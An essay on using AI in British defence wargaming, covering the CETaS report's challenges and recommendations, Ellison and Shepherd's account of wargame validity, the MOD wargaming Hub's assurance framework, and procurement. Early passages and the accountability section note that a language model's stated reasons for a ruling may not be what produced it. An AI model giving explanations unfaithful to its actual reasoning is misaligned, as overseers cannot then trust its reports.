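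The replay shows what caused the result inside the model, which may not be what would cause it in a war. A language model's explanation of its answer also does not always match what produced the answer. Matlin and colleagues list this among their safety concerns, and several experiments outside wargaming support the concern. An analyst who asks an AI red commander to explain an attack may get a sensible explanation that had nothing to do with the decision. Human players also make their reasons neater afterwards, though a good debrief can press them on those reasons.

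Contextual awareness is the ability to take account of the current situation, including whatever the rules leave out. League and Dawson found that in a set of Napoleonic games, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, repeating the historical record regardless of what had happened in the game so far. They don't report how many games were played. The fault is worrying for defence because planners mostly game crises that resemble past ones up to a point and then diverge. League and Dawson would look for that point by starting from the historical record and altering it a little at a time. They expect a fuller description of the game world to help.

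Sovereignty is about who controls the data and the system. Mouat gives a British example in *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities and Risks for Defence & Wargaming*. The MOD has an electronic system for live training that logs soldiers' positions, shots and hits, as well as the weather, and for 30 years it has paid to keep the data on its supplier Saab's system. These records could help check an adjudication model against how soldiers really shoot, if the ministry can extract them in a usable form.

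Controlling the model matters for validity as well as secrecy. If a company updates its model halfway through a study, the later games use a different model from the earlier ones. League and Dawson therefore recommend storing the model locally, although real decision-makers may consult more capable online models.

### Who answers for the result

Knack and Powell list accountability and liability first among their policy and ethical challenges. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision, and liability is legal responsibility for the resulting harm. A wargame rarely hurts anyone directly, but harm can come later if a commander adopts a bad plan or a ministry buys the wrong equipment. The sponsor, the designer, the analyst and the software supplier can then each blame one of the others. This concern is based on reasoning rather than any known case.

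Wargamers already have some remedies. A British handbook on influence wargaming, which Epstein cites, recommends that umpires record their reasons for a ruling and their confidence in it, and that someone else challenge the adjudication. The UK government's *Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework* includes an assurance step that rates a game's quality, validity and confidence levels. An AI umpire's log of reasons is less reliable than it looks, because the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the ruling. It would be safer to name a person who can overrule the AI and takes responsibility for its rulings, and to give that person enough time to read them.

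Knack and Powell also worry that AI may reduce the pressure on players to make decisions. This is a benefit for clerical work, and Panda and Reddie would welcome language models that help players think through an adversary's likely responses. It becomes a problem when AI makes the choice that the game was designed to draw out of the players. In the river game, the most useful thing the analysts learned was that the blue commander had misread the feint in the north. If an AI assistant had recommended releasing the drones on turn three and the commander had agreed, blue might have held the river, but the headquarters would have learned nothing about how its commander reads a feint.

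If AI made the commander's decisions in a training game, the commander would get no practice at deciding under uncertainty. This follows from the purpose of the game, so it needs no experiment to confirm it. Ellison and Shepherd likewise limit AI to a supporting role when the aim is to assess or improve human decisions. How much AI help is too much remains an open empirical question.

The argument weakens if commanders will have the same assistant in a real war. The UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024) calls the growing use of human-machine teaming in defence decisions "inevitable, necessary, and desirable". If so, a game that bans the assistant tests a kind of headquarters that will not exist. If the game allows it, analysts would need to record what the commander thought beforehand, what the machine advised and whether the advice changed anything. Otherwise they could not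 separate the commander's judgement from the machine's advice.

Players will need some preparation for this, which Knack and Powell treat as both psychological and technical. Wargames may be a good place to provide it. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes games in which people play alongside or against characters run by language models, to study how people and AI work together in intelligence. A player who has seen an AI colleague be confidently wrong in a game may be quicker to question one on operations, though this has not been tested either. Players should also know which other players are AI. Matlin and colleagues note that people in online game experiments often did not know that one of their opponents was an AI, and a commander who learns this afterwards may reasonably question what the game was testing.

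## What the report asked of the Ministry of Defence and what followed

The last of Knack and Powell's four recommendations is to commission research on "wargaming epistemology and decision-making in wargaming", meaning how wargames produce knowledge and how players reach their decisions. Wargamers have no settled account of what a wargame teaches or how, and this problem underlies many of these difficulties. The recommendation does not specify who should act on it, but its first word, "commission", suggests that it is meant for those who fund defence research, above all the Ministry of Defence and Dstl.

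The full text is on the slides of Ellison's (2023) conference talk, *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?* The reasoning is that designers who understood what makes a wargame effective could build AI tools that "augment rather than add uncertainty" to the validity of its results. For strategic games, Knack and Powell also want a better understanding of the measurable factors that affect outcomes and of the values decision-makers apply.

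Both matter when somebody programs a player. Frazer-Nash's red agents were trained with points for attacking and for winning quickly, and somebody had to choose those points. That is manageable for a fight over a stretch of coast, but in a game about an alliance, the programmer would have to decide how many lost ships are as bad as one lost ally, and a real government may never have worked that out.

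### Wargames as thought experiments

Ellison gave the talk at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst on 6 September 2023, on a panel that included Knack. The full paper, written with Andrew Shepherd, a colleague at the University of Lancashire, came out two years later. Ellison and Shepherd quote the CETaS report's fourth recommendation and set out to address it.

Ellison and Shepherd start by treating a wargame as a thought experiment. The players face opponents in an imaginary situation where the two sides' aims are incompatible. They draw on experience, facts and theory to form a picture of what is going on, and use it to choose moves they hope will achieve their objectives. Ellison and Shepherd call these pictures conceptual models, and suggest that they are the knowledge players produce in a wargame.

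The main output of a game is the players' decisions, because they partly reveal the models behind them to the analyst. Designers' and umpires' decisions are a secondary output, useful mostly for improving later games.

Ellison and Shepherd judge the validity of a game's insights by how faithfully the decisions reflect the players' models, not by whether the decisions succeeded. Success is a poor test because chance often affects the result, and because most decisions in war are tentative judgements that can't be marked right or wrong. Inconsistent decisions don't show that the game is faulty either, because two officers with different experience will see the same situation differently, and one officer may see it differently on two occasions.

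In the invented river game, red took the southern bridge by rolling a five. If red had rolled a two, blue would have kept the bridge, but the commander would still have misread the feint in deciding to hold back the drones.

Another commander might have held the drones back only because the plan said to keep them in reserve. The written orders would be identical, though the first commander needs better scouting and the second needs more freedom to depart from the plan. Ellison and Shepherd recognise that different models can lead to the same decision, and that the decisions may be the only evidence of the models. They want wargamers to agree on a method for working out what players were thinking, but don't have a finished one.

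The report identifies this as the best use for AI. Most games rely on a record of decisions and their consequences, plus feedback and participants' accounts. Organisers could collect much more, but sorting it takes time and specialist skills. AI could do some of that work, and new sensors could add data on players' behaviour and physical state. Simulations could map the decisions open to a player and estimate how likely each one is, so that analysts could compare these estimates with the actual choice. AI-generated documents and video could also make the scenario more absorbing.

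All these uses support human players without replacing them. In the talk, Ellison said that AI "can never replace a human when only a human will do". That is true by definition, so the argument depends on when only a human will do. According to the paper, AI can only play a supporting role as long as wargaming is mainly meant to assess and improve human decisions. Ellison and Shepherd admit that wargamers are still "several steps short" of using AI to improve validity, and they fear that excitement about machines that make decisions will draw funding elsewhere.

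### Forecasts and machine advisers

The argument works well for a sponsor who wants to learn about people, but less well for the river headquarters, which asked whether a plan would succeed. If the rules overstate the drones' chance of spotting a crossing, a commander's decision to rely on the drones reflects the commander's reasoning perfectly, but the headquarters may still adopt a bad plan.

Ellison and Shepherd could reply that nobody should use a wargame to make a forecast, and many practitioners would agree. The MOD's handbook says that wargames are not predictive, and Black and Darken value them for insight into decision-making. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power in Germany, similarly says that the distinctive value of wargames is data on how participants "perceive, choose, and adapt". It also cites Perla's "cycle of research", in which wargames, exercises and operations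 analysis feed into one another. For the river plan, an exercise could measure the detection rate, a simulation could estimate how often the plan works, and a wargame could show what commanders do with it.

That is a good reply about pure forecasting, but many analytical games address questions that are only partly about players' decisions. Ellison and Shepherd's own list of uses for wargames includes capability development, such as working out what equipment a force needs. A game can explore how officers would use a new drone, but whether the drone is worth buying also depends on how well it works, so analysts need to test the game's rules as well as the players' reasoning. Knack and Powell's request for the measurable factors behind strategic outcomes is relevant to those rules, and the thought-experiment account does not answer it.

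The account also doesn't fit some professional games well. Ellison and Shepherd insist on explicit rules, fixed in advance, and allow changes between turns only if the players learn of them before their next decision. But under free adjudication, which the MOD accepts, the umpire's judgement replaces most rules. Even in the semi-rigid river game, the umpire improvised the damage to the roadway.

A harder case is a real war in which commanders have AI advisers. Ellison and Shepherd leave aside whether AI should ever replace people in strategic decisions, but argue that human-centred games will have a place as long as human decisions influence the outcome at all. A commander with an AI adviser certainly has some influence, but one who accepts a recommendation without thinking it through has made a decision that reflects the software's model of the situation rather than their own.

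The report's test of validity is useful here, perhaps more than intended, because analysts who can establish whose reasoning a decision reflects can detect over-trust in the AI adviser. The adviser is then part of what they are studying, so "supporting role" no longer describes it very well.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* proposes experimental wargames, which would combine the realism of a wargame with the methods of social science, to study how AI that advises decision-makers might affect a nuclear crisis. Recruiting enough players would be one difficulty. Suppose half of all commanders would escalate without an AI adviser and 70% would do so with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 90 commanders in each group, all playing separately. They would probably have to recruit junior officers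 or students instead, and then argue that generals would behave the same way.

Practitioners are still unsure which high-stakes jobs AI could do, and the evidence doesn't settle the question. In slides for the Connections UK conference, Booth (2025) advises using AI for such jobs only if somebody can robustly validate the results and other methods aren't tractable. Booth gives examples of low-stakes and moderate-stakes tasks, such as making icons and summarising literature, but puts three question marks in place of high-stakes examples. The question marks may have been an invitation to the audience.

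### The Hub and its framework

The MOD's central wargaming hub, the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, opened on 21 March 2024 at Southwick Park in Hampshire. It has military staff, an embedded team from Dstl and a contracted team from BAE Systems. The CETaS report is unlikely to have prompted the hub, since Morgan was already presenting the plans for it in the month the report came out.

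The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub's *Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework* comes closer to the fourth recommendation, because it is about getting sound knowledge out of a game. According to the Hub, BAE Systems developed the idea for its contract bid after reviewing research on the built-in weaknesses of wargames. Later work explored how to bring in social-science methods and included a formal review of a series of games. The Hub doesn't mention the CETaS report in this account.

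The framework has five stages. The sponsor and the Hub first agree on a research question and how the sponsor will use the answer. A designer and an analyst then work together to build the game and a plan for collecting and analysing the data, and test both in playtests. During the game, the analyst can ask for changes if the play isn't producing the right data. The sponsor gets preliminary findings within 48 to 72 hours of the analysis stage and typically gets a written report in two to four weeks.

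The team does separate assurance work throughout all five stages. At the design stage, it decides what levels of quality, validity and confidence the game must reach. At the end, it rates what the game achieved and reports the results with caveats that reflect that rating. One run of the river game might pass if the headquarters only wanted ideas for further study, but it should fail if the headquarters meant to use the result to settle its plan. The team also considers whether the scenarios were varied and credible enough to avoid bias, which partly guards against repeating one wrong assumption many times.

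The Hub's booklet on the framework doesn't define validity, so the question Ellison and Shepherd tried to answer is still open. An analyst who agreed with them would check how well the game had captured the players' reasoning, while one who wanted a forecast would check the combat table. The two could reasonably rate the same game differently. Asking the sponsor to validate the preliminary findings also carries some risk. The sponsor may catch a misunderstanding, but a sponsor who dislikes a finding gets an early chance to argue it away.

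The framework's booklet mentions AI only in a cover credit that reads "Ai Generated". Even so, a team with two or three days to turn hours of discussion into preliminary findings has an obvious use for transcription and sorting software, and perhaps for a question-answering tool like the one Dstl tested.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD showcases integrated wargaming expertise at NATO’s Premier Concept Development Conference* (2025) calls the framework "a developing tool". It also reports that the Hub and Dstl's Defence Wargaming Centre signed a charter in 2024 to work consistently towards common goals. The Hub expects a general version of the framework to become the standard across UK defence. If that happens, British wargames will be easier to compare, and researchers will have a better chance of finding out whether AI improves them.

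### Procurement, data and skills

Knack and Powell list efficient procurement and approvals among the policy and ethical challenges. Delays are especially harmful with AI because models change so quickly. If the MOD had spent two years approving GPT-4 for a secret network, wargamers would have received a model that OpenAI had long since surpassed.

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) makes a similar complaint about defence AI as a whole. Complex procurement and difficulty getting security clearance for staff keep smaller and less traditional suppliers away. The committee wants the MOD to become more comfortable with risk and rapid development cycles. It found a gap between the department's rhetoric and reality, with AI too often treated as a novelty.

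Simona Soare of Lancaster University told the inquiry that 75 to 80% of companies in the sector were small enterprises or start-ups, and that fewer than one start-up in five lasted four years. If closures were spread evenly over those four years, more than 40% of start-ups that entered a two-year approval process when they were founded would close before it ended.

The House of Commons Defence Committee also called for better digital infrastructure and data management, more AI in military education, and easier movement of specialists between civilian and defence jobs. Wargaming teams would benefit from all of these. An analyst can't search the records of old games if each team stored them differently, and an umpire with some training in AI is more likely to notice a made-up treaty provision in a model's output.

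The inquiry supports Knack and Powell's concern but did not result from their report. The committee said it opened the inquiry because of the rapid advance of AI and its use in Ukraine, and it asked about industry and the MOD's priorities, not wargaming. Its specialist adviser was Kenneth Payne, who later ran the simulated nuclear crises between language models. In March 2026, the Council on Geostrategy's *Technology's integration in the British Armed Forces* still listed agile procurement among the enabling factors and challenges for military AI.

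Knack and Powell want both faster approval and careful checking, which can conflict. Their division of uses by risk suggests a compromise in which the MOD could approve transcription software quickly and keep the long process for software that determines who wins a battle in a wargame.

### Checking the AI as well as the game

Knack returned to trustworthiness, a concern of the CETaS report, in a January 2026 paper on AI assurance written with colleagues from the Turing Institute and Imperial College London. AI assurance means testing an AI system and giving other people good grounds for relying on it. Unlike the report, the paper covers defence and security generally and draws lessons for other sectors.

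The study found that some defence and security organisations had adopted AI assurance early while others were just starting, partly because they differed in technical skills, testing facilities and appetite for risk. Imperial College London also reports that demand for assurance comes partly from a desire for AI that gives a strategic or operational advantage. A defence customer may therefore want assurance for the same reason it wants the AI, which makes the cost easier to justify.

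A wargame that uses AI needs both AI assurance, which covers the software, and the Hub's assurance work, which covers the game. A transcription program might pass its tests with 98% of words correct and still spoil the analysis if most of the errors are in the names of units. A language model that gives sound rulings in tests could still do harm in a game if the players stop questioning them. Finding such problems requires watching people use the software in a real game and recording what they decide and why, the kind of research Knack and Powell asked for in 2023.
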